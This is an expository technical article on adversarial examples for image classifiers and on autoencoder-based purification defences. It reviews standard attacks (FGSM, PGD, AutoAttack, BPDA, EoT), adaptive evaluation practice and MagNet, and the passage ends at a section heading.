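# Conditional autoencoders as adversarial purifiers: removing perturbations by reconstruction before classification

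## Adversarial examples, autoencoders and the idea of purification

An image classifier is a program, now nearly always a neural network, that takes the pixel values of a picture and returns a label such as "cat" or "7". Small, deliberate changes to those pixels can make it return the wrong label. An adversarial purifier is a second learned model that rebuilds the picture before classification and is intended to remove the attacker's changes. Many purifiers are autoencoders, networks that learn to compress an input and restore it, and some also take in other information, such as a class label. The main question in evaluating a purifier is whether rebuilding the picture removes the effect of the attack, moves it to another part of the system, or only hides it from the test in use.

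### Adversarial examples

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) introduced the term "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They searched for the smallest change to an image that would make a classifier return a wrong label of their choosing, and for every image and every network they tried, they found a change that people could hardly see. Random noise was far less effective. A network still classified 51% of handwritten digits correctly when heavy noise had made them barely readable to a person, while adversarial changes about sixteen times smaller reduced the targeted networks' accuracy to zero. Some adversarial examples also transferred, meaning that an image computed against one network fooled another, at rates between 2% and 87% depending on the pair.

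Later work mostly fixes the size of the change in advance. In the definition that Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, use, x is an image with correct label y, and the classifier f gets it right. An adversarial example is then any valid image x′ with

‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε and f(x′) ≠ y.

The number ε is the perturbation budget, and how strict it is depends on how distance is measured. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, describe the three usual measures: L0 counts the altered pixels, L2 is Euclidean distance, and L∞ is the largest change to any single value. Under L∞ the attacker may alter every pixel, as long as no value changes by more than ε.

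The most common budget is ε = 8/255 under L∞. Digital images usually store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and researchers rescale this to run from 0 to 1, so one step is 1/255. With a budget of 8/255, an attacker can raise or lower each red, green and blue value by up to 8 steps, about 3% of the range. Much smaller changes can fool an undefended network. In one case, Carlini and Wagner fooled a large ImageNet classifier by changing only the lowest-order bit of each pixel.

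Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, argued that such small changes matter because they add up over many inputs. In a purely linear model with n inputs and weights of average size m, an attacker who pushes every input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign moves the output by εmn. The change in output therefore grows with n, even though each input still changes by only ε. For a small colour image with 3,072 values and ε = 8/255, the output moves by about 96m, as much as if 96 inputs of average weight had each moved across their whole range.

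Experiments on purifiers mostly use four public image collections. The budgets below are the usual L∞ ones, as in Croce and Hein's tests.

| Dataset | Content | Values per image | Classes | Training / test images | Usual ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Handwritten digits, grey | 28 × 28 = 784 | 10 | 60,000 / 10,000 | 0.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | Small colour photographs | 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 | 10 | 50,000 / 10,000 | 8/255 |
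| CIFAR-100 | Small colour photographs, finer classes | 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 | 100 | 50,000 / 10,000 | 8/255 |
| ImageNet | Larger colour photographs | usually 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 | 1,000 | about 1.28 million / 50,000 (validation) | 4/255 |

MNIST's perturbation budget is roughly 76 steps out of 255, much larger than the others. A person can still read the digit after a change of that size because nearly all the pixels are either ink or blank paper. Even with the larger budget, MNIST is a much easier test of a defence than CIFAR-10.

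### The standard attacks

Most attacks use the gradient of the classifier's loss L, a number that grows as the prediction gets worse. The gradient with respect to the image gives, for each pixel, the direction that makes the loss rise. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), from Goodfellow and colleagues, takes one full-sized step in that direction:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(f(x), y)).

It is crude and takes little computation, but it made one MNIST network misclassify 89.4% of the altered digits at ε = 0.25.

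Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps. After each one it projects the image back into the allowed region, which under L∞ means clipping any pixel value that has changed by more than ε. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues made PGD the standard test in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017). They restarted it up to 100,000 times from random points around the same image and kept reaching similar loss values, which suggested that other gradient-based methods would not do much better.

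The Carlini-Wagner attack looks for the smallest change that works instead of the worst change within a budget. It minimises

‖δ‖ + c · h(x + δ), where h(x′) = max(max_{i≠t} Z_i(x′) − Z_t(x′), −κ).

Here t is the label the attacker wants and the Z's are the network's raw scores for each class. The function h drops to zero or below once t has the top score, κ sets the margin by which t should win, and a search over c balances the two terms. Carlini and Wagner built the attack to test defensive distillation, a training method whose designers had reported that it cut attackers' success rate from 95% to 0.5%. The new attack succeeded every time, which showed that adversarial examples still existed and the older attacks had failed to find them.

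Croce and Hein designed AutoAttack to make that kind of mistake harder. It runs four attacks with fixed settings and counts an image as safe only if all four fail. Two are versions of PGD that set their step size automatically, and one of these uses a loss that does not depend on the scale of the network's scores. The third, FAB, looks for the smallest change that crosses a decision boundary. The fourth, Square Attack, uses random search instead of gradients, which helps against gradient masking, where gradients are misleading although adversarial examples still exist. In tests on 49 published models, accuracy under AutoAttack was lower than the original papers had reported for all but one model, and more than 10 percentage points lower for 13. Croce and Hein recommend it as a minimal test for a new defence, not a final one. It is still used to test purifiers, for example in *Purify Once,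 Edit Freely* (2026), which applies it to 1,024 ImageNet images at ε = 4/255.

### What the attacker knows

Two figures summarise a defence: clean accuracy, the share of unaltered test images that the system classifies correctly, and robust accuracy, the share it classifies correctly under a stated attack. Robust accuracy means little without a description of the attack, because it depends heavily on what the attacker knew about the system.

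In the glossary of *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*, Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues (2019) define a white-box attacker as one with complete access to the target model and a black-box attacker as one who can only observe its outputs. These terms are awkward for a purifier, because the attacker may know about two models, the classifier and the purifier. In *A Two-Pronged Defense against Adversarial Examples*, a presentation of their early purifier MagNet, Meng and Chen therefore ask separately whether the attacker knows the parameters of the classifier and those of the defence. A "black-box" result for a purifier can thus involve an attacker who knows everything about the classifier.

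Attacks on a purification defence differ in how much the attacker knows about the purifier. If g is the purifier and f is the classifier, the full system is f(g(x)). In an oblivious attack, the attacker does not know about g and computes x′ against f alone. The defender then checks whether f(g(x′)) is correct. In an adaptive attack, the attacker knows g and searches within the budget for an x′ that makes f(g(x′)) wrong. In a grey-box attack, the attacker has partial knowledge of the defence. Meng and Chen's grey-box attacker knows the set of possible purifiers but not which one the defender will pick at random for the session. Other researchers use the term for other kinds of partial knowledge, so any grey-box figure should be reported with what the attacker knew.

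Meng and Chen argued that defending against an attacker who knows everything is impractical, because the defender would have to either make adversarial examples impossible to find or build a perfect classifier. This describes the difficulty fairly, but secrecy is a weak basis for a defence if the purifier's design or weights later become public.

### Autoencoders

An autoencoder has two halves. The encoder turns an input x into a latent code z, a shorter list of numbers, and the decoder turns z back into an image of the original size. Training adjusts both halves to make the reconstruction loss small on average. As Bank, Koenigstein and Giryes (2020), in *Autoencoders*, note, this loss is usually the distance between input and output:

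‖x − dec(enc(x))‖².

Without some constraint, the encoder and decoder could simply learn to copy the image exactly, which is useless for purification because they would copy the attack too. The common remedy is a bottleneck, in which the code has fewer numbers than the image. The encoder then has to lose some information, and training tends to discard whatever contributes least to rebuilding typical images. If both networks are linear, the autoencoder finds the same flat subspace as principal component analysis, the classical method of compressing data. Nonlinear networks can learn a curved surface instead. Even a narrow code doesn't guarantee that the network won't copy, because, as Bank and colleagues point out, a powerful enough network could encode each training image as a single number that serves as an index into memorised images.

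Another remedy is to change the task. A denoising autoencoder receives a damaged image, for example one with random noise or some pixels set to zero, and has to return the original. This looks very close to what a purifier needs, except that a purifier has to remove damage chosen by an attacker after training, not by the designer.

The variational autoencoder (VAE), which Kingma and Welling (2013), in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes*, introduced, replaces the single code with a probability distribution over codes. For each image the encoder outputs a mean μ and a spread σ for every coordinate of the code. The model then draws z = μ + σξ, with ξ a fresh sample of standard normal noise, and the decoder rebuilds the image from z. Training maximises

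E_{q(z|x)}[log p(x|z)] − KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z)).

The first term is the expected reconstruction log-likelihood, which is the log-probability of the original image under the decoder, averaged over codes drawn from the encoder's distribution q(z|x). If the decoder's output is a normal distribution of fixed width, this term penalizes squared pixel error. The second term is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far q(z|x) is from a fixed prior p(z), usually the standard normal distribution. The whole expression is a lower bound on log p(x), the log-probability the model assigns to the image.

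With normal distributions, the KL term is ½(μ² + σ² − 1 − log σ²) for each coordinate. It is zero for a coordinate with μ = 0 and σ = 1, which carries no information about the image, and about 3.8 for one with μ = 2 and σ = 0.1, which encodes something specific. Detail therefore stays in the code only if it improves the reconstruction by more than it increases the KL term. This makes the method attractive for purification, because a faint perturbation may not improve the reconstruction enough to be kept. Real details such as a cat's whiskers may be lost for the same reason, which can reduce clean accuracy. A conditional VAE gives both encoder and decoder a further variable c, such as a class label, so the code need not carry information that c already supplies.

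### The manifold hypothesis

Rebuilding an image from a short code makes sense only if images have few degrees of freedom. According to the manifold hypothesis, they do. In *Deep Generative Models through the Lens of the Manifold Hypothesis*, Loaiza-Ganem, Ross and colleagues (2024) state its simplest form, which is that data with D values per item lie on an unknown smooth surface (a manifold) with far fewer than D dimensions. They argue informally that setting every pixel at random would, for all practical purposes, never produce a natural image.

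Researchers have tried to measure the dimension from the distances between neighbouring images. In *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning*, Pope, Zhu and colleagues (2021) estimated 26 to 43 dimensions for ImageNet, whose images have 150,528 values each. Their estimates were 7 to 13 for MNIST, 13 to 26 for CIFAR-10 and 11 to 23 for CIFAR-100, depending on how many neighbours they counted. These figures are rough. When *A Survey and Comparative Evaluation of Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (2025) ran eight methods on MNIST's images of the digit 1, most estimates fell between about 8 and 15, but one was 85.

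Pope and colleagues call the hypothesis controversial, and its strict version is probably too strong. Looser versions let the dimension vary from place to place, or require only that most images lie near the surface. Purification is compatible with either. VAEs present a complication, however, because Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues class them among the models that do not properly account for a low-dimensional surface, and diffusion models among those that do.

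### The purification recipe

Purification trains a model g on clean images so that its outputs stay close to the surface of natural images. The classifier f stays unchanged, and at test time the system returns f(g(x)) instead of f(x). *Fragile by Design* (2025) describes purification as projecting inputs back onto the manifold of clean data. *NADD* (2026) lists generative adversarial networks, autoregressive models, energy-based models and, more recently, diffusion models among the choices researchers have tried for g.

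Meng and Chen give two reasons for wanting such a defence. First, it does not modify the classifier, so an operator can add it to a system already in service. Second, it does not rely on properties of a particular attack, since g learns only from normal images, so it might work against attacks that have not been invented yet. The defence still requires training g and passing every input through it.

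Adversarial training, the main alternative, changes the classifier itself by training it on adversarial examples. Goodfellow and colleagues mixed FGSM examples into the training of an MNIST network and cut its error on such examples from 89.4% to 17.9%. Mądry and colleagues framed adversarial training as a min-max problem, in which the parameters θ are chosen to minimise the average of max L(θ, x + δ, y) and the maximum runs over all perturbations δ within the budget. Their CIFAR-10 network reached 45.8% robust accuracy against 20-step PGD at ε = 8/255, with 87.3% clean accuracy, compared with 95.2% clean accuracy for the same design under ordinary training. The gain held up under AutoAttack, which later measured 44.0% robust accuracy for this defence and 59.5% for a successor that used extra training data, while several rival defences collapsed. *DBLP* (2025) and *NADD* criticise adversarial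 training for generalising poorly to unseen attacks, and *DBLP* also objects to the computation needed to retrain the whole model. Both papers propose purifiers, so they are not neutral sources, but Mądry and colleagues' results partly support this criticism. At large budgets, networks trained only on FGSM examples had no robustness against PGD.

How well purification works depends on where adversarial examples lie. Meng and Chen suppose that some are far from the surface of natural images, where the classifier had no training data, and that others are close to its edge, where the classifier generalises poorly. An ideal projection onto the surface would remove nearly all random noise. On average, only about 43/150,528 of a random perturbation's squared length, or 0.03%, lies along a 43-dimensional surface in ImageNet's pixel space. But an attacker does not choose directions at random, and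 a trained g only approximates the ideal projection. If g is a neural network, then f(g(x)) is one too, and it can have adversarial examples just as f can.

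## Removing, shifting and hiding an adversarial effect

When an adversarial image no longer fools the classifier after purification, the purifier may have removed, shifted or hidden the adversarial effect. The definitions below concern one image x with correct label y, a perturbation budget ε and the full system f(g(x)).

The purifier *removes* the effect if no perturbation within the budget changes the full system's answer:

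f(g(x + δ)) = y for every δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

The purifier *shifts* the effect if the perturbation computed against f alone fails, but a different one within the same budget makes f(g(x + δ)) wrong. It *hides* the effect if such a perturbation exists but the attack used in the test does not find it. A better attack can therefore expose a hidden effect without any change to the purifier.

Removal and hiding look the same to whoever runs the test. As Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, point out, a failed attack means either that the model is robust or that the attack is too weak. Robust accuracy under any particular attack is therefore only an upper limit on the share of images for which the purifier has removed the effect. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, define the quantity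 a defender would really like to know as a worst-case loss, averaged over images. For a purifier it is

E[ max L(f(g(x′)), y) ], with the maximum over all x′ within ε of x.

Nobody can usually compute that maximum exactly, so every evaluation approximates it with an attack.

### The composition argument

The main argument against purification has three premises:

1. The full system f(g(x)) is itself a classifier, since it takes an image and returns a label.
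2. An attacker can compute its gradient, or approximate the gradient well enough to follow it.
3. A classifier built from ordinary neural networks has adversarial examples, unless g shrinks every harmful direction, meaning every direction in which a small change to the image would alter the label.

The full system therefore has adversarial examples of its own, and an attacker can find them, unless g does all of that shrinking. Premise 3 is about whether the examples exist and premise 2 is about finding them, so a defence that defeats only premise 2 has hidden the effect.

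### A two-pixel example

Suppose a linear classifier labels two-pixel images by the sign of the score w · x + b, with w = (3, −1). An attacker who may change each pixel by up to ε can raise the score most by adding ε to the first pixel and subtracting ε from the second. This perturbation, ε(1, −1), raises the score by 3ε + ε = 4ε.

Now suppose the two pixels of every natural image are equal, so natural images lie on the diagonal. The purifier projects each input onto the diagonal by replacing both pixels with their average. The perturbation's two components, ε and −ε, average to zero, so the purifier removes it entirely, and a defender who tests with this perturbation will see a perfect recovery.

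But the full system's score is now 3(x₁ + x₂)/2 − (x₁ + x₂)/2 + b = x₁ + x₂ + b. This is another linear classifier, with weights (1, 1), and the perturbation ε(1, 1) raises its score by 2ε. The purifier leaves this perturbation unchanged because it runs along the diagonal.

Whether halving the worst effect is enough depends on the image. If the correct answer is "negative" and the clean score is −3ε, the attacker can push the undefended score up to +ε but the purified one only to −ε, so the purifier has removed the effect. If the clean score is −ε, the adaptive perturbation brings the purified score to +ε, so the purifier has only shifted the effect. If the purifier also rounds its output to the nearest of 256 levels, it hides the effect. The slope of the score is then zero almost everywhere, so PGD has no gradient to follow, but ε(1, 1) still works about as well as before if ε spans several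 levels.

Purification can even help the attacker. Suppose that w = (3, 1) and that the first pixel of a natural image is always twice as bright as the second, so the purifier projects onto the direction (2, 1). Without the purifier, the worst effect is 4ε, from the perturbation ε(1, 1). The projection turns this perturbation into ε(1.2, 0.6), which raises the score by 3.6ε + 0.6ε = 4.2ε. The perturbation's Euclidean length falls from about 1.41ε to 1.34ε, but the first pixel now moves by 1.2ε, more than the attacker could move it directly. This can happen with an L∞ budget but not with an L2 budget, because an orthogonal projection never increases the worst effect under L2.

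For any linear purifier with matrix P, the worst effect is ε‖Pᵀw‖₁, which is ε times the sum of the absolute values of the full system's weights. It is zero only if Pᵀw = 0, and then every image gets the same score. An attacker can therefore always have some effect on a useful linear system, and the purifier can at best keep that effect smaller than the margin by which the clean image is correctly classified.

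### Do the premises hold for real purifiers?

The first premise holds by definition, but if g is random, the same image can get different labels on different runs, so an evaluation has to state what counts as a successful attack. Athalye and Carlini (2018), in *On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses*, counted a targeted attack on a randomised purifier as a success only if the system returned the attacker's label in 9 runs out of 10. Randomness can also cause errors without any attack. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, found that a random classifier based on VAEs mislabelled an unaltered image 5–10% of the time, so an attacker could resubmit the image until the classifier got it wrong.

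The evidence for the second premise is clearest when the purifier is an ordinary differentiable network. In *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser*, Liao, Liang and colleagues (2017) trained a denoising network so that the classifier's internal outputs on the denoised image matched its outputs on the clean one. Their main version kept 69.2% accuracy on ImageNet images attacked at ε = 16/255, and a close variant won a 2017 competition against 106 other teams. The paper describes the test as "white-box", but according to a footnote the attacks were oblivious. Athalye and Carlini then ran plain PGD through the denoiser and classifier together at ε = 4/255, which reduced accuracy to 0% and could produce any chosen target label.

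This is a very clear case of shifting. The denoiser is deterministic and has usable gradients, so it hid nothing, and existing techniques were enough to break it. The original test missed the weakness because it never searched for perturbations through the purifier. Carlini and Wagner had already broken MagNet the year before.

The third premise is an empirical generalisation, not a theorem, and a defender can reply that a good g does shrink the harmful directions. But some harmful directions run along the surface of natural images. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, studied Defense-GAN, which replaces each input with a similar image from a generative model. On MNIST they found adversarial examples that the generator itself could produce. A perfect projection would return such an image unchanged, just as the diagonal projection leaves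 ε(1, 1) unchanged. The real Defense-GAN gained some of its protection from projecting imperfectly, which disturbed many of these examples, and a second attack succeeded only 45% of the time.

Liu and Wei (2025), in *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*, measured the shrinking directly in purifiers that add random noise to an image and then clean it with a diffusion model, a network trained to remove noise in many small steps. With the random noise held fixed, the purifier shrank a neighbourhood of radius 1.004 around a CIFAR-10 image to a radius of 0.241. Most of the shrinking was in directions that lead off the surface of natural images, and changes along the surface largely survived.

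So the reply is partly right. Liu and Wei define a compression rate, ‖g(x + δ) − g(x)‖ / ‖δ‖, and average it over random perturbations. For one family of purifiers on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, robust accuracy rose steadily as the rate fell:

| Average compression rate | Robust accuracy with the noise held fixed |
|---|---|
| 0.552 | 0.1% |
| 0.420 | 1.0% |
| 0.299 | 8.6% |
| 0.231 | 23.7% |
| 0.201 | 35.3% |

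Liu and Wei's explanation is that compression shrinks the attacker's effective budget. At a rate of 0.231, a change of 8/255 affects the classifier roughly as much as one of 1.8/255 would without the purifier, so the only images protected are those the undefended classifier would still get right after that smaller change. Since ordinary classifiers fail at very small perturbations, a purifier that halves every perturbation gives almost no protection. Average compression rates also slightly overstate the protection. From these rates alone, Liu and Wei predicted 26.0% accuracy under attack but measured 23.7%, and for another purifier they predicted 40.9% but measured 34.9%. One likely reason is that an attacker can pick the directions that the purifier compresses least.

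### A closer image can still get the wrong label

A purifier's output can be close to the clean original without being classified correctly, and it can be classified correctly without being close. Designers still often judge purifiers by closeness, which is also what most autoencoders are trained for.

Liao and colleagues found both kinds of mismatch. Before their final design they tried two networks that minimised pixel error, a plain denoising autoencoder and a variant with extra connections that carry fine detail past the bottleneck. Under the oblivious attack at ε = 16/255, the results were:

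| Defence | Average pixel error | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0437 | 14.4% |
| Denoising autoencoder | 0.0360 | 36.7% |
| Variant with extra connections | 0.0164 | 13.8% |

The variant's images were less than half as far from the originals as the autoencoder's, yet the classifier did slightly worse on them than with no defence. Liao and colleagues found that the small perturbation left in these images grew from layer to layer of the classifier, until at the top it was nearly as large as the perturbation from the untreated adversarial image. They call this error amplification. Their final denoiser left more pixel noise in the image than the attack had added, but still scored 69.2% in the same test.

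Liu and Wei saw something similar with diffusion purifiers. Purification increased the average distance to the clean image from 1.077 to 3.641, even though it made the system more robust.

In the linear example, only the part of the remaining change that lies along w affects the score. With w = (3, −1), a leftover change of t(1, 3) has no effect however large t is, while a much smaller one along (3, −1) can change the predicted class. Reconstruction error counts both kinds of change, so it is weak evidence about robustness, whether it is low or high.

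### Gradient masking, BPDA and EoT

The staircase purifier is an example of gradient masking, for which Athalye and colleagues describe three common causes. A defence may contain steps with no usable derivative, such as rounding. It may be random, so that a gradient from one run is wrong for the next, or it may run a network many times in a loop, which makes the gradient vanish or explode on the way back. Purifiers are prone to all three. Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences accepted at a leading machine-learning conference in 2018 and found that seven relied on masked gradients. They broke six of these completely and one partially.

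Backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) gets around the missing derivative by running the real purifier forwards but replacing it with a similar differentiable function when computing the gradient. Many purifiers return something close to their input, so the simplest replacement is the identity function, g(x) ≈ x. The gradient of f(g(x)) at a point x̂ is then approximately the gradient of f alone, evaluated at g(x̂). Each step is slightly wrong, so the attack may need more steps. PixelDefend uses a generative model to look for a more probable image near the input. Its designers reported 46% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 and dismissed attacks on the full system as impractical. Athalye and colleagues used BPDA to reduce that accuracy to 9%.

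The identity can be a poor replacement, because two functions can have similar values but very different slopes. In the two-pixel example, the diagonal projection returns every natural image unchanged. An attacker who treats it as the identity will follow w = (3, −1) and keep producing ε(1, −1), the perturbation that the purifier erases. Approximating only the rounding and differentiating through the projection gives the correct direction, (1, 1). A failed BPDA attack may therefore mean only that the attacker chose a poor approximation. Tramèr and colleagues warn against treating BPDA as a general-purpose tool, and say that the function it replaces should already be almost differentiable.

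Expectation over transformation (EoT) deals with randomness. If r stands for the purifier's random choices, the attacker follows the average gradient over n runs:

∇ₓ E[f(g_r(x))] ≈ (1/n) Σ ∇ₓ f(g_rᵢ(x)).

One of the nine defences randomly resized and padded each image. Athalye and colleagues used EoT to attack it over many random choices of size and padding, which its designers had called "computationally impossible", and reduced accuracy from 32.8% to 0%.

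Attacks on purifiers often need both BPDA and averaging of the gradient over the purifier's randomness. ME-Net, for example, randomly deletes a large share of an image's pixels and rebuilds the image from the rest. BPDA alone left it with 35% accuracy on CIFAR-10. When Tramèr and colleagues also averaged the gradient over 40 random deletions at each step, accuracy fell to 15%.

The limits of EoT are less settled. Liu and Wei argue that it optimises against the average of many purifiers, whereas the test uses a single random one. On CIFAR-10, their diffusion purifier kept 71.9% accuracy under PGD and 59.3% under PGD with EoT, but only 23.7% when the attack and the test used identical random noise. They attribute the gap to gradient masking. That seems too strong as a general conclusion, because a real attacker does not know which noise the system will draw next. Carlini and colleagues let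 a defence keep the fresh randomness it draws for each input secret, provided the attacker knows its distribution. The 23.7% figure therefore measures accuracy against an attacker who knows more than the usual white-box attacker. It still shows that little of the measured robustness came from shrinking perturbations.

### Warning signs

Some experimental results suggest masking even before anyone has found the right attack. Athalye and colleagues list five:

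- One-step attacks do better than iterative ones.
- Black-box attacks do better than white-box ones.
- Attacks with an unlimited budget fail to reach 100% success.
- Random sampling finds adversarial examples that gradient attacks miss.
- A larger budget does not make attacks more successful.

If a white-box attack does worse than a black-box attack, it must be a poor one, because a white-box attacker can do everything a black-box attacker can. In *Adversarial Purification with Score-based Generative Models*, Yoon, Hwang and Lee (2021) tested a version of their purifier that used no random noise. It kept 76.87% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under BPDA, but only 47.6% under SPSA, a black-box attack that estimates the gradient by comparing the system's outputs at random nearby points. With noise added, the white-box attack was the stronger one, with accuracy at 69.71% under BPDA with EoT and 80.80%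 under SPSA. This offers limited reassurance, because black-box attacks that rely on the system's outputs tend to do poorly against random defences, as Tramèr and colleagues note.

Checking the signs that involve the budget requires no knowledge of the defence. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, an attacker with ε = 0.5 can turn every image into the same uniform grey, and no classifier can tell identical images apart, so if accuracy stays high at that budget, the attack is broken. Tramèr and colleagues add another sign: an adaptive attack that does little better than an oblivious one. They saw this in a defence that blends each input with other images. Its designers had reported 63.4% accuracy under an oblivious attack and roughly 57% under an adaptive one. An attack that computed gradients through the blending lowered accuracy to 43.9%, close to the 42.5% of the same classifier without the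 defence.

Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) object in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that researchers have come to use these five signs as a sufficient test for gradient masking, although a defense can mask gradients without showing any of them.

Zimmermann and colleagues propose a more direct check, planting an adversarial example to see whether the attack finds it. For each test image, they sample some points well inside the perturbation budget and others right at its edge. They replace only the system's last layer, training the new one to tell the two groups apart. Every point at the edge is then a known adversarial example for the modified system. If the original attack cannot find one, its failure against the real defence can't be trusted as evidence of robustness. The original evaluations of 11 out of 13 published defences failed this check.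 The check is limited for purifiers, because a purifier that removed all variation around an image would make the two groups indistinguishable, and the method skips images for which the new layer can't separate them.

### Rules for an adaptive evaluation

By 2020 nearly all new defences were published with some kind of adaptive attack, but this was not enough to show that a defence worked. Tramèr and colleagues broke all thirteen of the defences they examined, using known techniques. A frequent mistake was to reuse an attack that had broken an earlier defence without adapting it to the new one. Their advice largely agrees with that of Carlini and colleagues and Athalye and colleagues, and its implications for purifiers are listed below.

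The evaluation should state the attacker's budget and knowledge, and should assume that the defence's design is public. Carlini and colleagues allow a defender to keep a secret only if it is easy to replace after a leak and nobody can extract it by querying the system. The weights of a trained purifier do not meet the first condition well, since replacing them means retraining the purifier.

The attack should target the purifier g and classifier f together, as f(g(x)), and stay as close as possible to plain gradient descent. Its loss should rise only when the attack gets closer to success, because otherwise it wastes part of the budget. If g is random, the attacker should average gradients at every step, which works better than averaging the results of several failed attacks. The attack should run until more steps and restarts make little difference. If the defender changes the purifier after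 the evaluation, they have to attack it again.

An evaluation that uses several attacks should combine them image by image, as AutoAttack does. If one attack fools half of the images and another fools the other half, reporting either attack alone gives 50% robust accuracy, but the correct figure is 0%.

A fixed set of attacks can't replace this work. Tramèr and colleagues observe that for any given attack, one can build a defence that blocks it without being robust. AutoAttack had been applied to four of the thirteen defences they examined, and in two cases it succeeded only partially where their own attacks broke the defence completely.

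They also recommend testing the parts of a defence separately, which can change how much robustness is attributed to the purifier. ME-Net trains its classifier on rebuilt images, and when Tramèr and colleagues attacked that classifier with the purifier switched off, they could not get its accuracy below 10%. Their best attack on the full system left 15% accuracy, most of which may therefore have come from training on rebuilt images rather than from rebuilding the image at test time.

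## Autoencoders that reconstruct the input in one pass

The simplest purifier is an autoencoder that reconstructs the image in one pass and sends the result to the classifier. It needs little computation, but it is usually an ordinary neural network, so an attacker who knows it can compute gradients through it. Since 2014, researchers have tried to overcome this weakness by adding detectors, keeping the weights secret or changing what the autoencoder learns to reproduce. More recently, they have used networks built for image compression.

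### Denoising autoencoders

In *Towards Deep Neural Network Architectures Robust to Adversarial Examples*, Gu and Rigazio (2014) attacked four MNIST classifiers with the method of Szegedy and colleagues, which made each classifier mislabel at least 99.6% of the test digits. They then trained an autoencoder that compresses each digit from 784 values to 128 and reconstructs it. It learned to map attacked digits to the originals and to return clean digits unchanged. With the autoencoder in front, each classifier's error rate on attacked digits fell to between 2.2% and 2.7%, not far above the 0.9% to 2.0% on clean digits without it. An autoencoder trained on attacks against one classifier also cleaned attacks against the other three, with error rates of at most 9.2%.

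Even an autoencoder trained without adversarial examples worked fairly well. When Gu and Rigazio trained one to remove mild random noise, the error rate on attacked digits was between 4.9% and 11.5%.

All these attacks were oblivious. Gu and Rigazio then attacked the autoencoder and classifier as one network. These attacks succeeded with smaller changes than attacks on the classifier alone needed. The table gives the average distortion, which measures how far an attack has to move the pixels. The last column is for a different defence, a smoothness penalty.

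| Classifier | Classifier alone | Autoencoder in front | Trained with smoothness penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two layers of 100 units | 0.084 | 0.049 | 0.107 |
| Two layers of 200 units | 0.087 | 0.051 | 0.102 |
| Built on an autoencoder | 0.098 | 0.043 | 0.106 |
| Convolutional | 0.095 | 0.038 | 0.106 |

The purifier therefore made the system easier to fool for an attacker who knew about it. Unlike the orthogonal projection in the linear examples, which could never do this under a Euclidean budget, a trained autoencoder can amplify small changes in some directions and move a clean digit closer to a decision boundary. Gu and Rigazio attribute the result to the autoencoder having learned nothing about the classification task, which left it with more "blind-spots" with respect to that task.

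Their remedy was to drop the purifier and train the classifier itself to react less to small changes. Ideally, training would minimise

L(y, t) + λ‖∂y/∂x‖,

where t is the correct answer and ∂y/∂x records how much each output y moves when each input value moves. Since this was too expensive to compute, they penalised each layer separately and replaced the second term with Σⱼ λⱼ‖∂hⱼ/∂hⱼ₋₁‖, where hⱼ is the output of layer j. If no layer amplifies small changes much, the whole network can't either. The layer-by-layer version is stricter than it needs to be, however, and Gu and Rigazio acknowledge that it limits what the network can learn.

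The penalty raised the distortion an attacker needed by 8% to 27% and the error rate on clean digits by at most half a percentage point. The attacks still fooled the network every time. *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018), a survey, reports that the penalty was reasonably robust against this early attack, but that many stronger attacks had appeared since.

### How MagNet works

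*MagNet* (Meng and Chen, 2017) trains its autoencoders only on clean images, minimising the average squared difference between input and reconstruction. The main MNIST network halves the resolution in the middle. The CIFAR-10 network has three small layers and keeps the full resolution, so it has no real bottleneck. Only the slight random noise added to its training images discourages it from copying its input.

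At test time, MagNet runs an image through one or more detectors and rejects it if any of them flags it. Otherwise, MagNet reconstructs the image with another autoencoder, the reformer, and passes the result to the unchanged classifier. Meng and Chen expected the detectors to catch images far from the manifold of natural images and the reformer to correct those close to it.

One kind of detector uses the reconstruction error

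E(x) = ‖x − ae(x)‖ₚ,

where ae is the autoencoder and p is 1 or 2. An autoencoder trained on clean digits should reproduce a clean digit well and an unusual image badly. To set the threshold, the defender runs clean validation images through the detector and makes the threshold as low as possible without rejecting more than a chosen share of them. Meng and Chen allowed each MNIST detector to reject 0.1% of clean images, and on CIFAR-10 they allowed 0.5%.

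This detector misses attacks that the autoencoder reproduces closely. For CIFAR-10, Meng and Chen therefore added a detector that compares the classifier's output before and after reconstruction. If P = f(x) and Q = f(ae(x)) are the two lists of class probabilities, the detector computes their Jensen-Shannon divergence

JSD(P‖Q) = ½KL(P‖M) + ½KL(Q‖M), with M = ½(P + Q).

The divergence is zero if the two lists of probabilities are identical and grows as they become more different. Reconstruction should barely change the classifier's probabilities for a clean image, but may change them noticeably for an attacked one.

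When a classifier is very confident, the divergence can stay near zero even if reconstruction changes the raw scores substantially. Suppose one of two classes leads by 20 points in the raw scores before reconstruction and by 10 afterwards. The probability of that class is above 0.9999 both times, so the divergence is only about 0.00002. Meng and Chen therefore divide the scores by a "temperature" T before converting them to probabilities. With T = 10, the leads become 2 and 1, the probabilities become 0.88 and 0.73, and the divergence rises to about 0.018. Their CIFAR-10 system used two such detectors, with T = 10 and T = 40, and let each reject 1% of clean images.

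### MagNet's results and what its attacker knew

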